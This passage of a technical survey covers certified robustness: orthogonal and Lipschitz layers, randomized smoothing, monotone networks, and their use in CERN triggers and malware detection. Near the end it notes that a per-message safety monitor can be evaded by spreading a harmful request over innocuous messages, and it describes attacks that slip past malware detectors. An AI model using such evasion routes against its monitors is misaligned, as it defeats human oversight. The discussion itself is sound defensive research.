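The usual design, as in the opening section, gives every layer a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. If one layer shrinks the distance between two inputs, later layers cannot stretch it back, so the network responds less to that difference than the bound allows. Designers therefore favour orthogonal weight matrices, whose singular values all equal 1, so they rotate or reflect their input and preserve every distance. Brau and colleagues sort the methods for getting such matrices by whether the constraint is applied in the training loss, the network or the optimiser.

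Parseval networks, which Cisse and colleagues proposed in 2017, put it in the loss. They add to the training objective the penalty

(β/2) ‖WᵀW − I‖²,

where the norm is the root of the summed squares of the entries. The penalty is zero exactly when WᵀW = I, which is the definition of an orthogonal matrix. With the right step size, gradient descent on the penalty alone multiplies W by I + ½(I − WᵀW) at each step. A singular value of 0.5 then moves through 0.69, 0.87 and 0.975 to 0.999. In real training the classification loss pulls the other way, and only a few such steps are affordable per update, so the weights end up near the target instead of on it. Near misses compound: if each of 32 layers has a largest singular value of 1.01, the product is 1.37. The certificate remains valid if someone computes that number after training and divides by it, but the structure is then verified, not imposed.

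A parameterisation avoids the near misses. The optimiser adjusts a matrix θ with no restrictions on it, and a fixed formula turns θ into the weights that the layer uses. The Cayley transform is one such formula. Take

θ = [3, 1; 0.5, −2],

with a semicolon between the rows. Subtracting the transpose gives A = θ − θᵀ = [0, 0.5; −0.5, 0], which satisfies Aᵀ = −A. The layer's weights are

W = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹.

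Here I − A is [1, −0.5; 0.5, 1], and the inverse of I + A is [0.8, −0.4; 0.4, 0.8]. Their product is

W = [0.6, −0.8; 0.8, 0.6],

a rotation by about 53 degrees. Its columns have length 1 and are perpendicular.

This works for every θ. The inverse always exists: if (I + A)v = 0, then multiplying by vᵀ gives ‖v‖² + vᵀAv = 0, and vᵀAv is zero for any A with Aᵀ = −A, so v must be zero. Moreover,

WᵀW = (I − A)⁻¹(I + A)(I − A)(I + A)⁻¹ = I,

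because I + A and I − A can change places. A training step may move θ anywhere, and the layer stays exactly orthogonal. In the terms of the opening section, the class C contains every network that the formula can produce, and membership needs no check.

Other formulas only cap the singular values. Spectral normalisation divides W by its largest singular value. "Almost-orthogonal layers" (AOL) rescale the columns of W by a quick estimate that provably brings the largest singular value down to 1 or less. Residual layers, which add their input back to their output, need more care, because x + G(x) can have a constant as high as 1 plus that of G. One that works is

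x − τ Wᵀ max(0, Wx + b),  with 0 ≤ τ ≤ 2/‖W‖²,

where ‖W‖ is the largest singular value. Wherever this layer has a derivative, the derivative is I − τWᵀDW, and D is a diagonal matrix of zeros and ones that records which ReLUs are on. The eigenvalues of that symmetric matrix lie between 1 − τ‖W‖² and 1, hence between −1 and 1, so the layer cannot stretch anything.

All these formulas add computation to every training step, and they add more for convolutions, the standard layers for images. Extending the Cayley transform to convolutions means taking a Fourier transform and applying the formula separately at each frequency.

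Manifold optimisation drops the formula and keeps the weights themselves orthogonal. The 2-by-2 rotation matrices form a circle, with one matrix for each angle. An ordinary gradient step from the identity might change the first column from (1, 0) to (1, 0.1), which has length 1.005 and is no longer on the circle. A manifold optimiser keeps only the part of the gradient that points along the circle, then moves around the circle by that amount, reaching (0.995, 0.0998), which has length 1. In higher dimensions, the optimiser uses the matrix exponential to make this move.

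### What a 1-Lipschitz network can represent

Limiting the norms of a network's weight matrices can make it far less expressive than its Lipschitz constant suggests. The function |x| has slope 1 or −1 everywhere except at zero, and a ReLU network can compute it as max(0, x) + max(0, −x). But the two layers of that network each have norm √2, and scaling them down to 1 leaves |x|/2. Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2018) proved in *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation* that if a ReLU network's weight matrices all have norm at most 1 and its slope is 1 almost everywhere, then it is linear, whatever its depth or width. No layer can increase the slope, so each must preserve it. A ReLU that is off passes on no slope, so every unit that affects the output must stay on. A ReLU that is always on passes its input through unchanged, so the network is linear.

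Their remedy, GroupSort, is an activation that sorts its inputs within small groups. Sorting only rearranges numbers, so it preserves the length of the input vector. With groups of two, a network can compute the absolute value exactly using two weight matrices of norm 1. It maps x to the pair (x/√2, −x/√2), sorts the pair to get (|x|/√2, −|x|/√2), then takes the difference and divides by √2. Anil and colleagues also trained networks to reproduce cones of slope 1, with a score of 1 for a perfect fit. With 512 input dimensions and three layers, ReLU networks scored 0.46, networks that sort in pairs 0.72, and networks that sort a whole layer at once 1.00.

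They also proved that GroupSort networks can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function with a single output as closely as desired on any closed and bounded region. The proof limits the weights by their largest row sum of absolute values. They left open whether the result holds when the limit is on singular values instead, as in most certified classifiers.

ReLU does work in residual networks. With W = 1, b = 0 and τ = 2, the residual layer above becomes x − 2 max(0, x), which is −|x|. Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb (2025) proved in *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* that networks built from such layers can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with a single output. With suitably constrained linear maps between the layers, a width of d + 3 is enough for d inputs. Shi and colleagues have a related result for plain ReLU networks. With the group's refined product held below a fixed limit,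 deeper networks can approximate sufficiently smooth functions to any accuracy.

The theory is incomplete for networks with several outputs, such as classifiers with many classes. Murari and colleagues extend their approximation result to several outputs, but the networks in that version need not be 1-Lipschitz themselves. Brau and colleagues consider the general question open for Euclidean distance.

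Still, a short argument shows that the constraint need not stop a network from fitting its training data. Take two classes, and suppose that no training image of one lies within distance 2r of a training image of the other. Let

f(x) = ½ (distance from x to the nearest image of class B − distance from x to the nearest image of class A).

Each distance changes by at most ‖δ‖ when x moves by δ, so f is 1-Lipschitz. At every training image, f has the right sign and an absolute value of at least r, so its classification is certified within a radius of r. But f is a nearest-neighbour rule, which does poorly on new photographs. The practical difficulty is finding a 1-Lipschitz function that fits the training images and also has large margins on new ones.

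### Training for margins

A network of 1-Lipschitz layers can be certified at initialisation, but its certified radii may be close to zero. Rescaling the scores does not help because, as Chiron and colleagues note, doubling every score doubles both the margin M and the Lipschitz constant L, which leaves the radius unchanged. The training objective therefore has to reward large margins.

Certifying a radius ε requires a margin greater than √2 Lε, so the usual method is to subtract that amount from the correct class's score before computing the training loss. With L = 1 and ε = 0.5, the amount subtracted is about 0.71. If the correct class scores 1.2 and the runner-up scores 1.0, the example is correctly classified, but the loss is computed with the correct score lowered to 0.49. The example therefore counts as a mistake during training until its real margin exceeds 0.71. Tsuzuku and colleagues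 introduced the idea, but raised all the other scores instead of lowering the correct one. They warn that an extreme target radius makes a constant function the best solution.

Accuracy and robustness conflict well before that extreme. A common training loss turns scores into probabilities, and a network with L = 1 cannot make its scores differ enough between similar images to give them different labels with confidence in both. A higher L permits finer distinctions and usually better accuracy, but the certificate then divides by that larger L. Chiron and colleagues trained networks at a range of fixed values of L and found that the networks' stated confidence matched their actual accuracy best at about L = 32. They suggest using that match to choose L, and their method lowers L after each pass through the data if the network is overconfident and raises it if the network is underconfident.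 This is a reasonable rule for choosing a point on the trade-off, but it does not remove the trade-off.

### How far the approach has scaled

For years the main complaint about Lipschitz networks was that they worked only on small images. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, note that most earlier systems had at most 32 million parameters and improved little with size. They trace much of this to the computation needed to produce orthogonal matrices, and their own network uses manifold optimisation instead. Each update requires the exponential of a step matrix A. Large networks train with small steps, for which the exponential is very nearly I + A + A²/2, and this takes only a few matrix multiplications to compute. The approximation errors accumulate, so the optimiser replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one once per pass through the data.

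LipNeXt has no attention layers, whose sensitivity has no finite bound, and no convolutions either. Hu and colleagues prove that a convolution on a single channel, with edges that wrap around, preserves all distances only if it moves the image without blending pixels (apart from a possible change of sign). They therefore use plain shifts. A LipNeXt block works as follows:

1. It adds a learned number at each position in the image, which leaves the difference between two images unchanged.
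2. It mixes the channels with an orthogonal matrix R, shifts a quarter of them by one pixel (a sixteenth in each of four directions), and undoes the mixing with Rᵀ.
3. It applies another orthogonal matrix M and a learned offset.
4. It takes the absolute value of three quarters of the channels.

Only the last step can bring two images closer together, and no step can push them further apart. Removing the shifts reduced the accuracy of a CIFAR-10 model with 256 million parameters from 85.0% to 62.2%, because nothing else in the block compares neighbouring pixels.

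On ImageNet, a standard benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, the 2-billion-parameter version classifies 57.0% of test images correctly and certifies 41.2% at radius 36/255. Hu and colleagues trained a separate model of the same size for radius 1. It classifies 41.0% correctly, 16 points fewer than the first model, and certifies 22.4% at radius 1. That radius is still a modest change to a photograph, enough to alter every colour value in a 224-by-224 image by about two thirds of a brightness level.

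The best earlier result at radius 1 in their comparison was 14.2%, from LiResNet, which has 51 million parameters. At radius 36/255, BRONet, a 2025 network with 86 million parameters, certified 37.6%, or 40.7% when its training data included synthetic images from a generative model. LipNeXt is only half a point better than the higher figure and has about 23 times as many parameters, though it used no synthetic images on ImageNet. It trains efficiently for its size, taking 17.8 minutes per pass on a machine with eight H100 processors, against 10.5 for BRONet.

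In scaling tests on 400 ImageNet classes, adding width helped much more than adding depth. Quadrupling the width raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%, with no sign of levelling off, while quadrupling the depth from 32 to 128 layers raised it only from 26.2% to 26.8%.

The CIFAR-10 figures, in per cent, show what size and data each contribute:

| Network | Parameters | Accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | at 72/255 | at 108/255 |
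|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley (2021) | 21 million | 74.6 | 61.4 | 46.4 | 32.1 |
| AOL (2022) | 136 million | 71.6 | 64.0 | 56.4 | 49.0 |
| BRONet (2025) | 68 million | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| LipNeXt (2026) | 64 million | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 |
| LipNeXt (2026) | 256 million | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| BRONet, synthetic data | 68 million | 87.2 | 78.3 | 67.4 | 54.5 |
| LipNeXt, synthetic data | 512 million | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |

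Without extra data, the larger LipNeXt is more accurate than the smaller one but certifies fewer images at the two wider radii, which Hu and colleagues attribute to overfitting. Training on synthetic images raised the 68-million-parameter BRONet's certified accuracy at radius 108/255 by 12 points, more than any change of architecture has since 2022. Brau and colleagues cite a finding that each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set adds about 5% in certified accuracy, which is a real gain, but each further gain of that size requires doubling the data again.

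No later network seems to have exceeded LipNeXt's certified accuracy on ImageNet. In their July 2026 paper, Chiron and colleagues tested their method on CIFAR and Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet.

### The same bound from added noise

Randomized smoothing obtains a Lipschitz bound without restricting the network. It adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each of many copies of the input, classifies each copy, and outputs the most common class. Let p(x) be the probability that the original classifier assigns a noisy copy of x to class A, and let Ψ be the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Then Ψ⁻¹(p(x)) has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ for any original classifier.

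A classifier with a flat boundary shows where the bound of 1/σ comes from. If x lies on the A side at distance t from the boundary, a noisy copy stays on that side with probability p(x) = Ψ(t/σ), so Ψ⁻¹(p(x)) = t/σ. Moving x straight towards the boundary lowers this value by 1/σ per unit of distance, and no other shape of region makes it fall faster.

Now let p_A and p_B be the vote probabilities of the two leading classes. After the change of scale, the gap between them shrinks at a rate of at most 2/σ, so the certified radius is

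(σ/2) (Ψ⁻¹(p_A) − Ψ⁻¹(p_B)).

Brau and colleagues note that Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter published this radius in 2019, and that it has the same form as the radius for Lipschitz networks, a margin divided by a sensitivity. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is 0.64. More noise lowers the sensitivity but also makes the votes less decisive, which is the same trade-off between margin and L as in Lipschitz networks.

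Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a large network, so the operator estimates it by sampling, and the guarantee holds only with a stated confidence. Suppose the operator accepts a 0.1% chance of error. If the network classifies all of 1,000 noisy copies as A, the operator can conclude only that p_A ≥ 0.9931, which gives a certified radius of 1.23 at σ = 0.5. With 100,000 copies, all classified as A, the radius is 1.91, an increase of about 55% for 100 times the computation.

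Hu and colleagues report that the method usually takes thousands to tens of thousands of network runs per image, and that most published evaluations therefore cover at most 1,000 test images. They also argue that even an error rate below 0.1% rules the method out where certificates must be absolute. That seems too strict as a general rule, since few other parts of a deployed system fail so rarely, and more samples can lower the rate further. The amount of computation is a harder problem, particularly for a system that has to respond in real time.

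In exchange, smoothing works on networks that nobody designed for certification, including ones whose weights are secret. Because the noise imposes the structure, the certificate covers only the voting system as a whole. An operator who runs the original network without noise to save time has no guarantee.

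## The case for monotone networks

Monotonicity guarantees that raising certain inputs never lowers the output, however large the increase. A Lipschitz bound instead limits the effect of small changes in any direction. People who cannot write down the right function often still know which way an input should move the output. Nolte, Kitouni and Williams (2023), in *Expressive Monotonic Neural Networks*, predict loan defaults from 28 facts about each borrower, and for five of them the direction is hardly controversial. The predicted risk should never fall with more bankruptcies or a higher debt-to-income ratio, and never rise with a better credit score, longer employment or a higher income.

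### Non-negative weights are enough

Write S for the set of inputs whose direction is known. A function f is monotone in S if

f(x) ≤ f(x′) whenever xᵢ ≤ x′ᵢ for every i in S, and x and x′ agree on all other inputs.

An input that should push the output down enters with its sign reversed.

The simplest way to guarantee this is to forbid negative weights. In a layer σ(Wx + b), the activation σ must never decrease (as with ReLU), and no entry of W may be negative. If x ≤ x′ in every coordinate, then W(x′ − x) has no negative entries, so Wx + b ≤ Wx′ + b, and σ preserves that order. The next layer's inputs therefore rise or stay the same, so the same argument applies to every layer up to the output. In the first layer, the weights on inputs outside S may have any sign, because those inputs do not change in the comparison.

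Suppose a lender scores risk from the number of missed payments, x₁, and the debt in years of income, x₂:

h₁ = max(0, 2x₁ + x₂ − 1),  h₂ = max(0, x₁ + 3x₂ − 2),  f = h₁ + 0.5h₂.

For a borrower at (1, 1), both hidden units equal 2 and the score is 3. A second missed payment raises the units to 4 and 3, and the score to 5.5. If the weight of 0.5 were −3 instead, the same missed payment would lower the score from −4 to −5. With non-negative weights, another missed payment cannot lower the score for any borrower, including those unlike any in the training data.

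Like the parameterisations in the previous section, setting each weight to |v| or v², where v is an unrestricted number, enforces the constraint that weights are non-negative. *Learning Monotone Dynamics by Neural Networks* (2020) points out that this constraint is sufficient for monotonicity but not necessary. For instance, max(0, x) − max(0, −x) equals x, which is increasing despite the minus signs. But a network with negative weights needs a check for monotonicity after training, and Wurm's hardness result applies to that check.

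### Getting past convexity

The simple design has a serious weakness: Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto (2025), in *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks*, conclude that non-negative weights with ReLU activations can produce only convex functions, whose slope never falls as the input rises. This is because ReLU is convex and increasing. Adding convex functions with non-negative weights gives a convex function, and so does applying an increasing convex function to a convex one.

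Many real quantities level off instead. Take the target min(x, 1), which equals 0, 1 and 1 at x = 0, 1 and 2. The value of a convex function at 1 is at most the average of its values at 0 and 2. If the network comes within e of the target at all three points, then

1 − e ≤ (e + 1 + e)/2,

so e is at least 1/4, however large the network. Activations that flatten out at both ends, such as the sigmoid, remove this limit. But Sartor and colleagues note that they make training harder, because a flat activation passes back almost no gradient.

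Joseph Sill's 1997 design avoids the problem by taking minima as well as maxima. It computes several groups of linear functions with non-negative weights, takes the largest value in each group, and outputs the smallest of those:

f(x) = min over groups k of max over j in group k of (wₖⱼ·x + bₖⱼ).

Two groups with one linear function each give min(x, 1) exactly. The design can also approximate any continuous increasing function t on a bounded region. Lay a fine grid over the region, and for each grid point p build the group

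max(t(p), t(p) + K(x₁ − p₁), …, t(p) + K(x_d − p_d))

with a large K. This equals t(p) when x lies below p in every coordinate and climbs steeply otherwise. The minimum over all the groups is then close to the value of t at the nearest grid point above x. The drawback is that a fine grid in many dimensions has an enormous number of points, and each training example adjusts only the one linear function that sets the output. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) keeps the minimum of maxima but passes each group's maximum through a small monotone network of its own, and proves that the result is monotone and universal.

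Deep lattice networks, which You and colleagues introduced in 2017, rescale each input to the range from 0 to 1 using increasing one-dimensional functions called calibrators. A lattice then interpolates between values stored at the corners of a cube. With two inputs, the four values might be 0 at (0, 0), 0.3 at (1, 0), 0.5 at (0, 1) and 1 at (1, 1). The slope in the first input is a weighted average of 0.3 − 0 and 1 − 0.5, so it can't be negative. A lattice with any number of inputs is monotone if the values never fall as an input increases along an edge of the cube. *How to Incorporate Monotonicity in Deep Networks While Preserving Flexibility?* (2019) objects that a lattice with D inputs needs 2^D corner values, over a million for 20 inputs. Even so, according to *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* (2026), companies have used lattice networks in production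 ranking systems.

Runje and Shankaranarayana (2023) returned to non-negative weights and changed the activations. According to *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025), their first layer encodes the direction of monotonicity for each input, and later layers use only non-negative weights. Some units apply an ordinary convex activation σ(z), others apply its mirror image −σ(−z), and a third group applies a bounded activation made from the two. The mirror image of ReLU is min(0, z), so a single unit can produce min(x, 1) as min(0, x − 1) + 1.

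Sartor and colleagues proved that the bounded activation is unnecessary. Four layers are enough to approximate any increasing function if the activations alternate between ReLU and its mirror image. An equivalent construction uses ordinary ReLUs and weights that are all zero or negative, also with at least four layers. Negative weights can produce an increasing function because a decreasing function of a decreasing function is increasing. For example, 1 − max(0, 1 − x) equals min(x, 1), and both of its weights are −1.

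Nolte and colleagues use a different idea, which first appeared in *Robust and Provably Monotonic Networks* (2021). They start with a network g whose slope in each input lies between −λ and λ, and add a straight line:

f(x) = g(x) + λ × (the sum of the inputs in S).

The slope of f in each chosen input then lies between 0 and 2λ, so f is monotone and its sensitivity has a known bound. The bound on g has to apply to each input separately. If λ instead limited the Euclidean length of g's gradient, then with two chosen inputs the gradient of f would lie in a disc of radius λ around (λ, λ). That disc does not contain (0, 0), so f could never be flat in both inputs at once. With the per-input bound and the GroupSort activation from the previous section, the design can approximate any monotone function whose slopes stay within the limit. Nolte and colleagues had not proved this for the weight limits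 that worked best in training.

Monotone networks seem to lose little accuracy on small tables of data. In predicting reoffending, Nolte and colleagues' network reached 69.3% accuracy with 37 parameters, while a network whose designers verified its monotonicity after training reached 68.8% with 23,112. *Monotonic Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (Krasnov, Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) considers networks that turn data into features for later use. It shows that, under certain conditions, a monotone network needs at most twice as many output features as an ordinary one to group similar inputs in the same way. The guarantee then covers only the features, and a later layer that subtracts one feature from another can break it.

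### Monotone systems in control

Control theory has a parallel in which the signs of variables' effects on one another, whatever their sizes, support conclusions about long-run behaviour. A dynamical system is monotone if a trajectory that starts at least as high as another in every variable stays at least as high. This holds if raising any variable never slows the growth of any other, and such a system is called cooperative.

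Consider two proteins that promote each other's production:

x′ = −x + s(y),  y′ = −y + s(x),

where s is increasing and bounded. Suppose both levels are rising at the start. Then the state a moment later is at least as high as the starting state. Treat these as two starting states of the same system. Order preservation implies that the state at time t + h is always at least as high as the state at time t, so both levels keep rising. They are bounded, so they settle.

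The two variables do not always start out moving in the same direction, so the general theorem, which Morris Hirsch published in 1985, needs more conditions. The trajectories must stay bounded (x′ = x is cooperative, but its nonzero solutions grow without bound). The system must also be strongly monotone, meaning that raising any one variable at the start strictly raises all of them later. Under these conditions, almost every starting state leads towards equilibrium.

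The signs also do not determine which equilibrium the system reaches. With s(z) = 2.5z²/(1 + z²), the levels of the two proteins rise to 2 if both start at 1, but fall to 0 if both start at 0.4. If only one equilibrium is safe, the designer needs numerical values as well as signs.

Angeli and Sontag (2003), in *Monotone Control Systems*, extended the theory to systems with inputs and outputs so that engineers could study what happens when they connect monotone parts. Negative feedback is the difficult case because it breaks the order. Sontag's later review, *Monotone and near-monotone network structure (part II)*, lists a series of small-gain theorems for such loops. A delayed loop shows why they need a number as well as a sign:

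x′(t) = −x(t) − k·x(t − τ).

In the feedback loop x′(t) = −x(t) − kx(t − τ), x settles to zero for every delay τ if k is between 0 and 1. If k is 2, x oscillates with growing amplitude once τ exceeds about 1.2. A feed-forward network has no feedback loop, so the monotonicity of its output follows from its weights alone, but an AI system that acts on its own earlier outputs does have a feedback loop.

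### Choosing collisions at CERN

The LHCb experiment at CERN's Large Hadron Collider uses the Lipschitz-plus-line design to decide which particle collisions to keep. Its detector produces about 4 terabytes of data per second, of which the experiment can store 10 gigabytes. *Applications of Lipschitz neural networks to the Run 3 LHCb trigger system* (Delaney, Schulte and colleagues, 2023) describes a two-stage selection. The networks run in the second stage, and any collision they reject is permanently lost.

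Two networks search for beauty hadrons, heavy particles that typically travel about a centimetre before they decay. One handles decays that leave two charged tracks, and the other handles decays that leave three. Each has four hidden layers of 16, 32, 64 and 32 units. The two-track network has nine inputs, and its score never falls as any of four inputs increases: three measures of momentum perpendicular to the beam, and one of how clearly the tracks miss the collision point. The three-track network has 17 inputs, and the same constraint applies to seven of them. Extreme input values are capped before they reach the network, which preserves the constraint because capping never reverses the order of two values.

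The physicists wanted monotonicity because they hope to find long-lived particles that nobody has seen and that therefore cannot be in the training simulations. In a simplified test with two inputs, Nolte and colleagues found that an unconstrained network rejected candidates that had travelled unusually far. Their monotone network kept a nearly constant share of long-lived particles, but lost a few per cent of all the particles it was meant to select. Delaney and colleagues then tested the full two-track network on a simulated decay left out of training. It kept more of the far-travelling candidates than an unconstrained network of the same size, and about as many of the rest. *Review of Machine Learning for Real-Time Analysis at the Large Hadron Collider* (2025) reports better performance than that of the decision trees used in the previous run.

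The share of candidates kept still drops at very long flight distances. Flight distance is not one of the four constrained inputs, and Delaney and colleagues explain that other inputs can look more like background when a particle travels far. The theorem still holds because it compares two candidates that differ only in the constrained inputs, whereas two real particles usually differ in the others as well.

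### Malware: the guarantee on paper

Malware detection seems an even better fit, because attackers look for changes that lower the score. They add harmless-looking content to a malicious file until it outweighs the evidence against them. This doesn't work against a monotone detector, because adding content can't lower the file's score.

Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, began with the attacker's options. For each feature they considered whether an attacker could cheaply switch it on, switch it off, do both or do neither. They discarded those that an attacker could change either way, along with others that did not fit the monotone model, and kept about half of 200,000 features. A program can easily import extra library functions, for example, but it often needs the ones it already has. A trusted digital signature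 works the other way round, being easy to strip and hard to obtain, so they counted its absence as the suspicious value. They then trained monotone decision trees on data from over a million programs. (The argument from monotonicity does not depend on the model being a neural network.)

Incer and colleagues also flagged a file whenever either the monotone detector or an ordinary one did. The pair caught 73% of malware, nearly as much as the ordinary detector alone, with 1% false alarms. Within their threat model, attackers could not hide the 56% that the monotone detector caught.

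Fleshman, Raff and colleagues (2018), in *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, applied the idea to MalConv, a neural network that reads a file's raw bytes. Adding content got 95.4% of malicious files past the ordinary version and 0.6% past a version with non-negative weights. They also attacked spam filters, using full knowledge of the weights. Adding a few words got every message past the ordinary filters, but an attacker could not get any message past the non-negative filters by adding words, however many were added.

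### How the claim fared

The theory predicted 0% for MalConv, not 0.6%. Fleshman and colleagues traced the difference to the input format. During training, the network had learned to treat a filler value as weak evidence of malice, and adding content to a file removed some of that evidence by leaving less filler. A more basic problem is that MalConv first converts each byte into eight learned numbers, and a change to the file may lower some of them. Non-negative weights in the later layers preserve the order of the numbers they receive, but the file itself has no corresponding order. *Mal2GCN* (2021) cites three later studies that found the non-negative version vulnerable to added content.

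In 2019 the security company Endgame held a public contest with 50 malicious files and three detectors, including both versions of MalConv. Ceschin, Botacin and colleagues (2019, *Shallow Security*) got all 50 files past all three. The contest required each altered file to behave as before, which is much looser than allowing only added content. A monotone guarantee does not cover the other changes this rule allowed.

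Ceschin and colleagues also ran the detectors on a clean Windows installation. The non-negative network had missed the altered malware, yet it flagged 87.72% of the 448 programs and 80.55% of the 2,422 library files as malicious. The ordinary MalConv flagged 71.21% and 56.40%, so the training data or the threshold probably explains more of the false alarms than the constraint does. The third detector, which used decision trees, raised no false alarms. Nobody can evade a detector that flags every file, so a robustness figure means little without a false-alarm rate.

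Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, state the conditions that the original argument needed. Let φ turn a program into features and let f score the features. If every change available to the attacker leaves each coordinate of φ the same or higher, and f is increasing, then no such change can lower the score f(φ(program)). The proof needs both conditions. Many standard features fail the first because they record proportions, which can fall when something else is added to the program. *Against All Odds* (2020), which describes the winning defence in another evasion contest, used absolute counts in its monotone model for this reason, and treated the model as one of several layers.

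Gimenez and colleagues tested monotone and unconstrained networks with eight attacks on 200 malicious files per model. On EMBER, a standard set of several thousand features, the monotone network withstood all the attacks for 71.5% of the files, compared with 82.0% for the unconstrained network. On 40 features chosen because attackers can hardly lower their values, both networks reached 100%. Only the monotone network came with a proof, but the unconstrained network was far better at separating malware from harmless files. Most of the practical benefit in these tests came from the choice of features.

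The price in ordinary use varies widely. In the table, AUC is the probability that a random malicious file scores higher than a random harmless one:

| Source | Task and measure | Ordinary | Monotone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incer and colleagues | Malware caught at about 1% false alarms | 74.6% | 61.9% |
| Fleshman and colleagues | MalConv, accuracy | 94.1% | 89.4% |
| Fleshman and colleagues | Spam from 2006, accuracy | 96.5% | 82.6% |
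| Fleshman and colleagues | Spam from 2007, accuracy | 99.7% | 93.6% |
| Gimenez and colleagues | Decision trees on EMBER features, AUC | 97.5% | 92.7% |
| Gimenez and colleagues | Decision trees on 40 chosen features, AUC | 92.3% | 76.2% |

Part of the loss in the first row comes from the discarded features, since the ordinary detector used all of them. The guarantee also covers only files that the detector already recognises as malware. Incer and colleagues trained a monotone model on data up to February 2014. It caught 56.7% of the malware in the scans that immediately followed, but only 32.7% in scans from June. The ordinary model declined about as steeply.

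Microsoft added monotone models to its antivirus service in late 2018. It acknowledges that they catch less malware overall than ordinary models, so it runs both kinds. One monotone model protects about 200,000 devices a month from malware that the other models miss. Microsoft also describes malware with trusted signatures, some of which criminals obtained by impersonating real businesses. Incer and colleagues had judged it practically infeasible for an attacker to get such signatures, though their short list of vetted signers would exclude many of the fraudulent ones.

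The newest detector avoids much of this drawback. *More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) treats an Android app as a set of text strings, such as the permissions it requests. An unconstrained network turns each string into a list of numbers. For each position in the list, the detector keeps only the largest value found in the set, and a monotone network scores the result. Adding strings can't lower any of these maxima, so it never lowers the score. If one string is worth 3 and ten others are worth −1 each, an ordinary detector that adds up evidence gets −7, whereas the maximum is still 3.

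Only the final network must be monotone, so the first can learn anything about individual strings, including strings that never occurred in training. Herzog and colleagues used 224,965 apps and tested over 30 months. None of their five families of attack evaded the detector, and it had the best combined precision and detection rate under attack. However, they limited the attacks to additions and excluded removal and obfuscation, although they consider both feasible.

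### What a language model would need

Cooper, Nadali and colleagues (2026), in *Monotonicity as an Architectural Bias for Robust Language Models*, propose some monotone relationships for language. For example, more supporting evidence should not weaken a conclusion, and an added safety instruction should not make a response more permissive. These are reasonable as statements about meaning, but a model receives a string of words, and adding a few words can cancel an instruction or reverse a claim. In the terms of Gimenez and colleagues, a proof would need to define a map φ from text to ordered features and show that every allowed change to the text moves φ in the right direction.

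Cooper and colleagues get their features from experiments. They collect pairs of prompts that people have put in order, and train linear probes to find directions inside the model that match the order. Let A be the matrix of those directions and h the model's internal state. They replace the feed-forward part of each layer with

F(h) = h + A⁺g(Ah),

where g is a network with non-negative weights and AA⁺ is the identity matrix. Multiplying by A gives AF(h) = Ah + g(Ah), so a state that ranks higher along the chosen directions still ranks higher afterwards. The proof covers that step alone. The attention layers have no such constraint and can reverse the order before the next step, and Cooper and colleagues claim no certificate for the whole model.

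Cooper and colleagues tested the design on T5-small, a model with 60 million parameters, by asking it to summarise news articles. An attack that swaps up to five words succeeded on 19% of articles, against 63% for a comparable model without the constraint. A standard score for summary quality fell only from 25.0 to 24.2. They attribute the large improvement in robustness to monotone layers weakening the model's gradients, which the attack uses to choose its words, so an attack that does not use gradients might do better. Their other attack, a fixed string placed before every article, barely affected any of the models. They did not test whether the model would refuse harmful requests.

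None of these works provides text features with an agreed direction and a proof that the features respect it. Even with such features, a fully monotone refusal score would have the same drawback as a monotone malware detector. Innocent context could never lower the score, so a pharmacist asking about lethal doses would score no lower after explaining the reason for the question.

A narrower claim is possible for a monitor that scores each message in a conversation separately and keeps the highest score. By the argument of Herzog and colleagues, adding friendly messages can never lower the result. Rewording a message still can, and a harmful request spread over several innocuous messages may never produce a high score.

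## The case for building the property into the architecture

If no setting of a network's weights can break a property, training cannot break it either, because training only chooses weights. Corrupted data, a badly designed reward or an unlucky starting point can make the network useless, but they cannot make it break the property. Nobody has to check the property again after retraining. A penalty in the training loss does not guarantee the property, since it acts only on the cases that come up in training.

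The orthogonal layers and non-negative weights covered in the last two sections build a property into the architecture by constraining how a network's output responds when its input changes. Designers have also built in stability over time and hard limits on a controller's actions. The transformers behind most of today's language models also have a built-in limit on how much they can compute before they output text.

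### Predictions that cannot diverge

Engineers often train a network to predict how a system moves. The network takes the state x and returns the state's rate of change f(x), and a computer adds up the changes to simulate the future. A pendulum with friction comes to rest, but an ordinary network trained on recordings of one may predict motion that grows without limit from some state the recordings did not include.

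Manek and Kolter (2020), in *Learning Stable Deep Dynamics Models*, prevent this by training two networks together. One proposes a rate of change f̂(x), and the other computes a Lyapunov function V(x), the energy-like quantity of stability proofs. A fixed formula then corrects the proposal:

f(x) = f̂(x) − ∇V(x) · max(0, ∇V(x)·f̂(x) + αV(x)) / ‖∇V(x)‖².

Here ∇V is the gradient of V, which points in the direction where V rises fastest, and α is a positive number that the designer picks. Under the proposed motion f̂, V changes at the rate ∇V·f̂. If that rate is −αV or lower, the max is zero and the formula leaves the motion unchanged. Otherwise, it removes just enough motion along ∇V to bring the rate down to −αV.

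With V = x₁² + x₂² and α = 1, the state (1, 0) has V = 1 and ∇V = (2, 0). If the first network outputs (1, 3), V would rise at a rate of 2. The max is 2 + 1 = 3, so the formula subtracts (2, 0) × 3/4 = (1.5, 0) and returns (−0.5, 3). V now falls at a rate of 1. The sideways speed is still 3, so the model can match the swing speed in the data while it moves inwards.

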